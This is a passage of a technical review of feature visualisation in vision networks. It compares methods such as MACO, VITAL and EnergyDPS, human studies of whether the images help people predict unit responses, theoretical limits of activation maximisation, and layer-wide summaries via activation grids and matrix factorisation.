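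MACO still involves a trade-off between activation and realism. On one vision transformer, removing the random crops and the noise raised the average class score from 5.05 to 11.7. It also increased the distance between the generated images and real photographs of the class, measured in the network's activations, from 617.9 to 707.3.

Fixing the magnitudes can rule out the pattern a unit responds to most. An image of only fine, even stripes has almost all its energy in a few waves, so MACO cannot produce it, however strongly a unit responds to it. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may have to depart from the spectrum of natural photographs, and that their own quality measures would score such an image lower. They also warn that a realistic image does not necessarily explain the network.

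### Matching the activations of real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) builds an image that produces activations in the network's layers similar to those of real reference images, instead of maximising the activation. For a class, the references are random photographs of that class. For a hidden unit, they are the patches of training photographs that activate it most, with at most one patch per photograph.

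The comparison ignores where in the image an activation occurs. For each channel, VITAL sorts the activations at all positions by size, does the same for the references, and averages the squared differences. Suppose a channel that responds to ears has the activations 0, 5, 0 and 1 at four positions of a reference image. Sorted, these are 0, 0, 1 and 5. A new image with one ear in a different place might give 5, 0, 1 and 0, which sort to the same list, so the difference is zero. An image covered in ears gives 5, 5, 5 and 5. The squared differences are 25, 25, 16 and 0, with an average of 16.5. VITAL therefore favours the image with one ear over the one covered in ears, which activation maximisation would favour.

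Photographs of beaks often contain grass, and matching all the activations would reproduce the grass too. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the unit. They obtain the estimate by tracing the unit's activation backwards through the network, layer by layer. If the estimate is wrong, the image may include something irrelevant or omit something the unit responds to.

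The VITAL team tested whether the images are recognisable using CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. CLIP identified the class of 67 per cent of VITAL's images for a 50-layer ResNet, compared with 69 per cent of real photographs and 13 per cent of MACO's images. The ResNet assigned only 29 per cent of MACO's images to the intended class. Fel and colleagues had reported much better results for MACO, with six other classifiers recognising 82 to 97 per cent of its images for another version of ResNet. The two teams used different networks and settings, which may account for part of the gap. Both teams also report favourable results from studies with people.

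VITAL scores highly partly because of its method. An image that reproduces the activations of real photographs of a class should be easy to classify, and Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that one of their measures of realism is aligned with what VITAL optimises. The images also depend on the collection of references. VITAL produced images of groups of fruit for the hidden channels most relevant to "pineapple". Görgün and colleagues think this shows that the network has overfitted to training photographs of pineapples among other fruit. But VITAL takes its reference patches from those same photographs, so some of the fruit could come from the references. If the collection contains no example of something that activates a unit, VITAL has no reference from which to show it.

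### Steering a diffusion model with a prompt

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at every step until an image remains. It learns to do this from photographs with added noise. Many diffusion models also accept a text prompt, and two methods from 2025, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, search for a prompt whose images strongly activate the chosen unit. DiffExplainer adjusts the numbers that encode the prompt, which need not correspond to real words, while DEXTER searches only among real words.

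*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompts are too limiting. A prompt can specify a candle, but a hidden unit may respond to a kind of mesh or curve that has no name, and the search is limited to images that prompts produce. In one of the paper's tests on a hidden feature, DEXTER's best image had an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15.

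DiffExplainer's images reached high activations, but for many features they showed something quite different from the photographs that activated the feature most. Zhou and colleagues treat this mismatch as a failure of the method, but it may mean that the feature responds to more than the top photographs show, since an image with an equally high activation is also evidence about the feature.

### The closest distribution to natural images

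Zhou and colleagues propose replacing the single best image with a distribution, which gives a probability to every possible image. Let p(x) again be the probability of an image among natural images, and let s(x) be the activation it produces. Among all distributions with an average activation of at least m, they look for the distribution q that is closest to p. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

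KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log(q(x) / p(x))

This is zero if q and p are the same, and it grows as q gives more weight to images that are rare in nature.

The solution follows from a small thought experiment. Move a tiny probability ε from image a to image b. The average activation changes by ε(s(b) − s(a)), and the divergence changes by ε(log(q(b)/p(b)) − log(q(a)/p(a))). In the best distribution, every such move must cost the same divergence per unit of activation gained. Otherwise one could combine a cheap move with the reverse of an expensive one, which would lower the divergence and leave the average unchanged. If β is this common price, log(q(x)/p(x)) must equal βs(x) plus a constant, so

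q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A higher required average means a higher β. If natural images already meet the requirement, β is zero and q equals p.

Suppose there are only three images, with natural probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and activations of 0, 1 and 3. For β = 1, the formula multiplies these probabilities by 1, e and e³, which gives 0.90, 0.245 and 0.201. Dividing by their sum, 1.346, gives the new probabilities:

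| | Natural | β = 1 | β = 2 | Cut-off at activation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 (activation 0) | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Image 2 (activation 1) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Image 3 (activation 3) | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Average activation | 0.12 | 0.63 | 2.28 | 3 |
| Divergence from natural | 0 | 0.33 | 2.84 | 4.61 |

A cut-off keeps only the images above a certain activation, in their natural proportions. With a cut-off of 2, only the third image remains, so the result doesn't show that the unit also responds weakly to the second.

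### Objections to top photographs and single best images

Zhou and colleagues regard the usual search for top photographs as a cut-off of this kind and object that its results can be unstable. In the example, a cut-off just below 1 leaves the second and third images with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, while one just above 1 removes the second image. With the exponential formula, a small change in β changes every probability only slightly.

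They also prove that, at the same average activation, a cut-off never gives a distribution closer to natural images than the formula does. The cut-off just below 1 gives an average of 1.2 and a divergence of 2.30. The formula gives the same average at β ≈ 1.39, with probabilities of about 0.47, 0.19 and 0.34 and a divergence of 1.02. Its divergence is lower partly because it includes the first image almost half the time, even though that image doesn't activate the unit at all. A distribution closer to natural images can therefore include images that don't show what the unit responds to.

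Another objection is that images above a high activation cut-off tend to exceed it only slightly, because higher activations are rarer still. This is a problem when researchers pick at random from all the images above the cut-off, but less so when they show the top four or nine. Zhou and colleagues object to showing only the top images because the same few extreme examples then represent the whole unit. *Feature Visualization* had already reduced this problem by including photographs with low and middling activations.

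They object mainly to the penalty in activation maximisation. An image that maximises s(x) − λR(x), where R penalises, for example, differences between neighbouring pixels, is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The search therefore amounts to assuming that natural images have probabilities proportional to exp(−λR(x)). Real photographs don't follow that distribution, so the result mixes features the unit responds to with features that lower the penalty.

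Even if the distribution is right, its most probable member can be untypical. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but almost every sequence that occurs has roughly 60 heads. Likewise, the best image for a unit may be an extreme case that hardly resembles the images that normally activate it. This objection also applies to VITAL's single image, although VITAL doesn't maximise the activation.

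### Drawing images from the new distribution

Nobody can list all natural images, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model in place of p(x). Their method, EnergyDPS, works without a prompt:

1. Start from random noise.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image hidden in the current noisy one.
3. Run this estimate through the network under study and record the unit's activation.
4. Compute how a change in each number of the noisy image would affect that activation.
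5. Remove some noise as usual, and add a small change that raises the activation, with a strength set by β.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the last step of the diffusion process.

EnergyDPS samples from the formula only approximately. Exact sampling would require the difference between the new distribution and the original at every noise level. This is not available, so EnergyDPS uses the activation of the estimated clean image instead. In the experiments on a real network, Zhou and colleagues also departed from the formula by switching off the guidance whenever the activation passed a set cap.

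### The toy experiment and the real network

Zhou and colleagues first tested the theory on points in a plane, drawn from four round clusters. The "activation" depended only on a point's direction from the centre. At average activations of 5, 6 and 7, the formula stayed closer to the original distribution than a cut-off did. At 6, an event's probability differed from its original value by up to 0.31 with the formula and up to 0.42 with the cut-off. The formula's results also changed less when the required average rose slightly.

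In another comparison in the plane, optimisation with a penalty ended up far from the original distribution. But the penalty depended only on a point's height, not on the four clusters, so this failure is weak evidence about penalties designed for images. EnergyDPS also had an advantage in this comparison because it could use an exact formula for removing noise.

The experiments on real images used DINOv3, a large vision model. The units were features found by a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits activations into separate components. For 100 randomly chosen features, Zhou and colleagues tuned three methods to similar activations:

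| | EnergyDPS | "MACO" | DiffExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.20 | 16.51 | 15.34 |
| Image quality, QualiCLIP | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Image quality, NRQM | 6.78 | 4.49 | 6.75 |
| Clarity of the shared concept, four human raters (1–4) | 2.88 | 2.02 | 1.79 |

For the last row, raters saw four images per feature without knowing the method, described what the images had in common, and scored how clear that common element was. The table averages the scores of all four human raters, while the human averages in Zhou and colleagues' main text, 2.92, 1.92 and 1.95, match only the first three raters. All four preferred EnergyDPS, but by very different margins. One gave it 2.90 against 2.77 for "MACO", and another gave it 3.57 against 1.02. Two AI models also gave it the highest scores.

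The comparison has other weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues describe their "MACO" as optimising pixels directly, whereas Fel and colleagues' method changes only phases, so the result may not apply to the original MACO. The raters also did not score the top photographs, so it is unclear whether EnergyDPS images are clearer than photographs found by simply searching a collection. In Zhou and colleagues' set-up, that search took over 70 minutes per feature, while generating an EnergyDPS image took 96 seconds. However, a single pass through a collection can record the activations of every feature at once.

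The two measures of image quality are of little use for judging whether an image shows what the unit responds to. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 images of faces, QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and NRQM hardly changed. Both scores were still higher than those of MACO, even though a model of faces is poorly suited to showing most features. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the explanations depend on the chosen diffusion model and that a narrow one can distort them.

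Very different images can also produce nearly the same high activation. In another test, the researchers guided EnergyDPS with both a feature and a prompt describing a great white shark. As they strengthened the prompt, the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18, but the content of the images changed markedly. They take this as a warning against adding outside goals to the search.

The clearest case for looking at a whole distribution of images is a feature whose top photographs suggested a tennis ball. At lower activations, the EnergyDPS images mostly showed green surfaces and court lines, often without a ball. As the activation rose, a ball became prominent and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the single best image would probably have thought the feature detects balls and missed its response to courts.

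Guided images still become less natural as activation increases. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues measured the distance between guided images and the diffusion model's ordinary output. The distance was 30 at an average activation of 6 and 65 at an average of 16, compared with 0.3 between two sets of ordinary output. They acknowledge that a preference for natural images can hide unnatural patterns that matter to the model being explained. The static from an unconstrained search is one example.

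### Very different images with a similar response

The tennis example varies the activation and shows how the images change. One can also hold the activation roughly constant and look for the changes that a unit tolerates, known as its invariances. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, do this with a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze. They start from a reference image x*, usually one built to excite the unit as much as possible, and search for images x with two aims:

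- make the distance ‖A(x) − A(x*)‖ as large as possible, where A(x) contains either the pixels or the activations of an earlier layer;
- make the difference |a(x) − a(x*)| in the unit's activation as small as possible.

The two aims conflict, so the search favours images for which any candidate that does better on one aim does worse on the other. It tries out variations and builds on the most successful. Because it does not use gradients, it suits systems whose inner workings are inaccessible, such as a living brain.

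Tausani and colleagues applied the method to 77 output units of a 50-layer ResNet trained to resist adversarial examples. When they maximised the distance in pixels, the new images differed from the references by 271 on average. This is more than the median distance between two ImageNet photographs, and the greatest possible distance for images of this size is about 388. The activation fell by an average of 34 per cent, but ordinary rotations, shifts and changes of size could reduce it much more while changing the pixels less.

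The kind of change depended on where they measured the distance. For a unit that responds to cups, maximising the distance in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Using a middle layer mainly changed texture and colour, and using a late layer changed the viewpoint or added more cups. A single best image has one brightness, one texture and one viewpoint, so it can't show which of these the unit's response depends on. The 2017 diversity term also produces several images for one unit, but it doesn't require them to produce similar activations.

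These images can also show that a network has less in common with people than it seems to. Tausani and colleagues asked 25 people to assign images to one of 12 classes. For the ResNet trained to resist adversarial examples, people recognised the best images about as well as real photographs, which suggests that the network and people rely on similar features. But they recognised the stretched images less often when the distance came from a deeper layer, so this network also tolerates high-level changes that people find hard to interpret. For an ordinary ResNet, by contrast, late-layer changes gave the most recognisable images.

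Stretch-and-Squeeze produces its images with a generator trained on natural images, which again limits what the method can find. The stretched images for the ordinary ResNet lacked the fine patterns that usually appear in the best images for such networks, and Tausani and colleagues attribute this to the generator. A unit may also tolerate many changes that the generator cannot produce.

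## Do the images help people predict what a unit does?

A synthetic image can look natural and suggest a clear idea without helping people predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. Ratings of an image's clarity don't test this, because the raters never make a prediction. Since 2020, several research groups have asked people to predict how units will respond.

### Choosing between two photographs

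In the standard test, a person studies reference images for one unit and then sees two new photographs, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly. The person has to pick the one with the higher activation. Guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, so a score reliably above that means the person has found useful information, ideally in the reference images.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to hidden channels of GoogLeNet. Ten people who knew such networks worked through 45 channels. For each channel, they saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, which were either synthetic images made with the 2017 recipe or photographs from ImageNet. In a control condition, they saw no reference images.

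The two new pictures were always photographs, taken from opposite extremes of the channel's activations over 50,000 ImageNet images. Participants also learned after every answer whether they were right. Borowski and colleagues made the test easy on purpose, to find out how helpful the images can be at best.

Participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4 per cent of cases with synthetic images (margins are two standard errors). They were close to chance without reference images, so the synthetic images clearly contain useful information. But they did better with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline, choosing correctly in 92 ± 2 per cent of cases. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

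In a second experiment, with 23 people and different channels, participants again did better with photographs. Given the same arrangement of nine strong and nine weak examples, they scored 91 ± 3 per cent with photographs and 72 ± 4 per cent with synthetic images. The score for photographs hardly changed from the first experiment, but the score for synthetic images fell ten points from 82 per cent, so it seems to depend quite heavily on which channels researchers test.

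The drop probably doesn't come from the participants' lack of experience. Ten of the 23 were experts and 13 were lay people, and Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.44). A sample this small could miss a modest difference, but people evidently don't need to know how these networks work to do the task.

The depth of the layer also made little difference. Participants did reasonably well in most layers, whether the channels responded to stripes and colours or to parts of objects, and in most layers photographs helped more than synthetic images. Only the lowest and highest of the nine tested layers seemed slightly harder. Channels that the researchers had picked because their synthetic images looked easy to interpret were at most slightly easier than random ones, which weakens the suspicion that published examples make the method look better than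 it is.

Results for individual channels varied much more. For one channel, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic images, but nine did with photographs. For another channel, it was the other way round. Borowski and colleagues suspect that channels become difficult when their reference images are very diverse or show something for which people have no concept. They also say they were often surprised that participants chose correctly.

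Borowski and colleagues argue that a useful explanation has to help with natural images, because people mainly want to know how a network treats those. This is their reply to the objection that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the new pictures are photographs too. They also found that the synthetic images produced activations about ten times as high as the photographs did. When they stopped the search early, at the activation level of the photographs, the synthetic images showed hardly anything meaningful. The recognisable synthetic images are therefore exaggerations, and a person has to work out what a normal case would look like.

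### Getting the right answer by elimination

A person can pass the standard test without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weakly activating references all show corn and one of the new photographs shows corn, the other photograph is the better choice, whatever it contains. Several of Borowski and colleagues' participants reported using the weak examples this way.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how often people can choose correctly by elimination. They kept the weakly activating photographs but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal little or nothing about what strongly activates the unit. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0 per cent of 2,480 trials for a 50-layer ResNet and in 53.6 per cent of 1,840 trials for the vision transformer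 ViT-B/32.

Part of any score in the standard test may therefore come from elimination, and how much varies between networks. But elimination can't fully explain why photographs work better than synthetic images, because Borowski and colleagues also ran trials without any weak examples. When the only reference was a single strongly activating image, participants scored 73 ± 4 per cent with a photograph and 64 ± 5 per cent with a synthetic image.

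### Hiding part of one photograph

People can also pass the standard test with a wrong idea of what the unit does. If a unit responds to branches but its top photographs all show birds on branches, someone who thinks it responds to birds will still correctly choose a new photograph of a bird on a branch over one of a car. Synthetic images are supposed to be most useful in such cases.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people can tell what activates a unit from what merely appears beside it. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, one with a grey or coloured square placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other with the square where it left the activation highest. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. A rough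 idea of the scene is no longer enough for this task, because with the bird on the branch, participants would have to know whether hiding the bird or hiding the branch matters more.

The experiment ran online, with 50 people in each of five groups. Four groups saw nine reference images each: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The fifth group saw no reference images.

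| Reference images | Two photographs (Borowski and colleagues, first experiment) | One photograph, two hidden parts (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60 ± 3% |
| Synthetic | 82 ± 4% | 67 ± 4% |
| Other kinds | 92 ± 2% (photographs) | 66 to 67% (photographs, mixture, blurred) |

People without any references did better than chance because some squares obviously hide more than others. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object remains most visible was right 63 per cent of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer area. People who saw the synthetic images scored about four percentage points higher than these rules.

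The differences between the four kinds of reference image were not significant, though with margins of three to five points, a small difference could have gone undetected. But if the argument for synthetic images were right, they should have had a clear advantage in this kind of test, and there was no sign of one. The mixture was no better either, although practitioners often look at both kinds of image together.

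Careless participants probably don't explain the low scores. Zimmermann and colleagues excluded anyone who failed their attention checks, and the two lead researchers, who took the test themselves, scored only one to six points higher than the online participants. The team also repeated part of the 2020 experiment online and again found that photographs were more helpful, so the change of setting doesn't explain the low scores either.

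The test's design may partly explain the weak results. A square of fixed size can't cover exactly the part of a photograph that matters, and in some trials the two copies produced fairly similar activations. People tended to do better when the difference was larger. They did very well on a few units, including one that apparently responds to a pattern of yellow and black, but were close to chance or slightly above it on most.

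### Newer kinds of synthetic image

These experiments used the 2017 recipe, so better images might have produced better predictions. Fel and colleagues tested this for MACO, their method that fixes the strength of the waves in an image. They recruited 191 people online in September 2023, excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, and analysed the answers of the remaining 174. Participants saw MACO images with or without a mask that fades out unimportant areas, images made with the 2017 recipe, or no images.

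The task again involved two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden. Fel and colleagues report the results as differences in log-odds, where the odds are the number of right answers per wrong one. Compared with no images, MACO raised the log-odds by 0.69 with the mask and by 0.92 without it, both highly significant effects. The images from the 2017 recipe did not change the log-odds significantly.

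Someone who would be right 60 per cent of the time without images gives 1.5 right answers for every wrong one. An increase of 0.92 in log-odds multiplies those odds by about 2.5, which gives 3.8 right answers for every wrong one, or 79 per cent. The increase for the 2017 recipe, about 0.26, would lead to 66 per cent, which is close to what Zimmermann and colleagues found for these older images.

MACO's result is the best evidence that improved synthetic images can help people predict what a unit does. But Fel and colleagues tested only units in the output layer, each of which stands for a class such as "broccoli" or "cowboy boot". A participant who recognises broccoli in the synthetic image only has to choose the copy in which the broccoli is still visible. Hidden units often respond to things without a name, and the test doesn't show whether the images help people predict what those units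 do. The study also had no group that saw photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO images help more than photographs found by a simple search through a collection.

The scores also depend on where the squares go. In a pilot study, Fel and colleagues placed them by the same rule as Zimmermann and colleagues. One of the two squares often covered only background, so people were right 83 per cent of the time without seeing any explanatory images. For the main study, Fel and colleagues placed that square on another object or on another part of the same object. Absolute scores from different occlusion tests are therefore not comparable, even if the instructions are almost the same.

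In 2025, Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL, which matches the activations of real photographs, in a study with 58 people. In the main part, participants rated how well an image fitted a class name and how well an image for a hidden unit fitted photographs that strongly activate the unit. They also described images in their own words, but they made no predictions in this part. VITAL did better than the other methods in all three tasks, and descriptions of its images were much closer in meaning to the correct class.

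The free descriptions are the most convincing of these results, because participants had no class name or photographs to guide them. The comparison with photographs is less convincing, because VITAL uses such photographs as its references. Görgün and colleagues also report that VITAL came first in a simpler multiple-choice test that followed earlier protocols, including MACO's.

### Larger and newer networks

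GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and much larger vision models have since replaced networks of its kind. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine models with the standard test, using 80 units from each. Neither the size of the model nor the size of its training dataset affected people's scores, and the newest models seemed harder to interpret than older ones.

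Colin and colleagues' experiment on elimination casts doubt on rankings of this kind. In the 2023 comparison, participants scored 83 per cent for the 50-layer ResNet and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32. Subtracting what people score with uninformative references leaves 23 points for the ResNet and about 26 for ViT-B/32, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the order of the two models reverses.

This conclusion depends on the method of correction. The ResNet's higher starting point also leaves less room for improvement, 40 points instead of 46. Participants achieved about 57 per cent of the possible improvement with both models, so by this measure the two are equally interpretable. The experiment is a good reason to distrust a three-point difference in the standard test, but it doesn't show that the transformer is easier to understand.

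Colin and colleagues therefore replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. They tested six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. To avoid polysemantic neurons, they used features found by sparse autoencoders as the units. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs, and maps showing where in those photographs the feature was active. They then either clicked where in a new photograph they expected the feature to be active, or described the feature in words.

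The scoring of the clicks takes into account that some features are active in a small spot and others almost everywhere. Let p be the share of the photograph's pixels where the activity is no higher than at the clicked pixel, and let m be the same share for a pixel with average activity. The score s is then

s = 0.5 · p/m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

If the feature is concentrated in a small area, m might be 0.8. A click at p = 0.9 then scores 0.75, and a click at p = 0.4 scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but it is the score for a spot with average activity. Clicks spread evenly over this photograph would score 0.35 on average. Guessing therefore scores lower for concentrated features than for diffuse ones, which puts models with concentrated features at a slight disadvantage.

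| Model | Training | Score for clicks (median, × 100) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

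The four models at the bottom are foundation models, which developers train for general use and then adapt to many tasks. All four did worse than ViT-B, a model of about the same size trained on labelled images. A model's performance on practical tasks did not predict how well people understood its features. This result, from a better test, agrees with the 2023 finding that progress in vision models has not made them easier to interpret.

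Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their performance. They were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located worst and described with the least agreement. Colin and colleagues point out that other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a good example of interpretability. The result casts doubt on studies that only ask people how clear an image seems.

Models scored higher when their features were active in small areas and their activations grouped things into the same broad categories as people do. DINOv3 fits the pattern, because its training encourages local features and it scored well above its predecessor. But a correlation across six models is weak evidence of causation. The study also can't show whether synthetic images are useful, since every participant saw them together with photographs and maps.

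### Different routes through the network

Tests with people show how useful an image is, but not why it fails. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024; first appeared in 2023) looked for a reason inside the network. If an image built for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units across the layers as photographs of cats do.

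They checked this for the output units of GoogLeNet. In every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. They then rescaled it so that two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, score 1, and two photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane, score 0. For example, if the correlation in some layer is 0.6 for two cats and 0.4 for a cat and an aeroplane, a correlation of 0.45 between a cat and the synthetic cat image becomes 0.25.

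Through the first two thirds of the layers, the values were close to 0. In these layers, the network's processing of the synthetic cat image was about as similar to its processing of a cat photograph as its processing of a pizza photograph would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

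Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a synthetic image can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but the mismatch continues into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects, where it is harder to dismiss. Their conclusion is still rather broad for the experiment, which examined images made for output units with the 2017 recipe. An image for a hidden unit passes through fewer layers, so there are fewer places where its processing can become unusual. An image that is processed unusually can also still give people a correct hint, as the 82 per cent in the standard test suggests.

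VITAL would probably do better in this comparison because it resembles VITAL's own objective. But a good result would not prove that an explanation is good. Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as a necessary condition, like an X-ray that can reveal a fracture but can't show that a patient is healthy.

### Why the extremes don't determine the rest

Geirhos and colleagues also ask whether any improved version of activation maximisation could guarantee correct predictions. They assume an ideal case in which the search finds the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, and the user learns both values. The user must then predict the activation for another image.

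Two units can have identical visualisations but respond differently to other images. Suppose an image has two pixels with brightness x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. Unit A computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂, and unit B computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both units have their highest activation, 1, when both pixels are white, and their lowest, 0, when both are black, so their visualisations are identical. But if the first pixel is white and the second is black, unit A has an activation of 0.9 and unit B has an activation of 0.1.

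A user who doesn't know which unit the images came from can always guess the value halfway between the lowest and highest activation, which is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of reading the two images can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, there is another with the same two images whose activation on some input differs from the user's prediction by at least half the range. The images also can't guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

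Knowing more about the unit helps surprisingly little. The guarantee also fails for units whose activation never falls as a pixel gets brighter, and for plain weighted sums of two or more pixels, as in the example, though it holds for a weighted sum with a single input. If the user knows that the activation changes only very slowly from one image to the next, they can at least tell from the images whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

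The result for weighted sums depends on which images the search can use. If the search had to keep x₁² + x₂² fixed instead of limiting each pixel, the best image would be proportional to the weights, as Erhan and colleagues noted in 2009 for first-layer units. The images for A and B would then differ, so a user could tell the units apart. But this works only because the activation is a simple sum. In deeper layers, the best image doesn't determine the response to other images under either rule.

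Showing users more images, such as a varied set or examples with intermediate activations, gives them more information than the theorems assume. But without further assumptions, they still can't be certain how a unit will respond to a new image, even after seeing its responses to a hundred others.

### A particular unit and a particular observer

The theorems don't show how often predictions fail in practice. They show that every way of reading the images fails for some unit, but a person could still read the images of a particular unit correctly. Unlike arbitrary functions, trained networks learn from photographs of the world people know, so a person who sees an image full of fur may correctly guess how the unit responds to a dog, a cat and a bald man.

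The standard test supports this reply. People judge whether an activation is near the top or the bottom of the range, which is almost the same question as the easier version in the theorems, and they were right far more often than chance. But the test uses only photographs from the two extremes, where mistakes are least likely. Results also differ so much between units that a good average is weak evidence about any one of them. Someone who wants to rely on an interpretation of a unit has to test it on that unit, with photographs that weren't used to form it.

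Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend synthetic images for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They advise always combining the images with other methods, such as real examples. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading while its behaviour on photographs stays practically the same.

### Real examples depend on the collection

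Real examples have done at least as well as synthetic images made with the 2017 recipe in these tests, but they can mislead in a way that the tests can't detect. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated units in the language model BERT. A unit's top sentences from one collection of texts often had an obvious theme, which seemed to show what the unit responds to, but its top sentences from another collection could suggest a quite different theme.

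Each theme may be accurate for its own collection. A unit might respond to some complicated property of sentences, and the sentences that have most of this property might be about sport in a collection of encyclopaedia articles but about something else in a collection of novels. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to common text collections covering only a narrow part of the possible sentences in English.

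Photographs have the same problem. Borowski and colleagues took both the reference photographs and the new ones from ImageNet, as did Zimmermann and colleagues. A participant who has learned what a unit responds to within ImageNet can score very well, even if the unit responds to something else in drawings, satellite pictures or medical scans. Comparing the top examples from several collections makes this mistake easier to notice, if at least one collection contains cases where the first interpretation fails.

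## Groups, maps and words for a whole layer

Even if people could interpret every unit's picture correctly, there would be too many to look at. GoogLeNet has more than 5,000 channels. For each one, a reader might want a synthetic image for the highest activation, another for the lowest, and four photographs from each end of the range. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, calculates a total of more than 50,000 images.

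Separate pictures also don't show how channels work together. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) points out that several neurons can respond together to represent one concept. Just as someone can know the alphabet without knowing any English words, someone who has seen every channel's picture may not know which combinations the layer uses.

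### One picture for each position

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combines all the channels at one position into a single picture. To picture an activation vector v, the search raises the dot product h · v rather than a single channel's activation. Here h is the activation vector that the new image produces. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so if v is (3, 4, 0), the second channel counts slightly more than the first, and the third doesn't count at all.

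Repeating this for every position gives an activation grid. For the ResNet layer, the grid contains 196 pictures arranged to match the photograph, so the picture at the dog's ear might show a floppy ear and some fur. The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (0.3, 0.4, 0) give the same picture, although the first response is ten times as strong. Olah and colleagues therefore scale each picture by the length of its vector, which is 5 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

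The grid shows what the layer responds to at each place, but it mixes the channels. If a picture shows both an ear and fur, a reader can't tell which of them raised the score for "Labrador retriever". Listing each channel's total contribution to the score separates the ear from the fur, but doesn't show where in the photograph they were. The reader also has to look through all 256 channels again, and Olah and colleagues estimate that understanding the many channels with a slight effect would take hours.

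### Six groups instead of 256 channels

Many channels and positions respond together, so a few groups can describe most of what they do. To find such groups, Olah and colleagues write the layer's activations for one photograph as a table A, with a row for each position and a column for each channel. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates A as the product of two smaller tables:

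A ≈ W · H

With six groups, W has 196 rows and 6 columns and contains the strength of each group at each position. H has 6 rows and 256 columns and contains the strength of each channel in each group. Together they have 2,712 numbers (1,176 + 1,536), about 5 per cent of the 50,176 in A. A reader sees six pictures, one for each row of H, and six maps showing where each group is active.

A layer with three positions and three channels might have these activations:

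| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Snout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ear | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Right ear | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Nose | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Two groups reproduce this table exactly. An ear group has the channel strengths (2, 1, 0), and its strengths at the three positions are 2, 1 and 0. A nose group has the channel strengths (0, 1, 3) and is active only at the nose, with strength 1. The fur channel belongs to both groups.

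The method allows no negative numbers, so one group can't cancel part of another. Without this restriction, the same number of groups could match the activations more closely. Olah and colleagues accept the larger error because, in their experience, the restricted groups seem more independent and more meaningful.

The method minimises the sum of the squared errors, but that sum doesn't show what is missing. A total of 25 could mean that 100 activations are each wrong by 0.5, which may be harmless, or that one activation of 5, the only sign of a collar or a leash, has disappeared.

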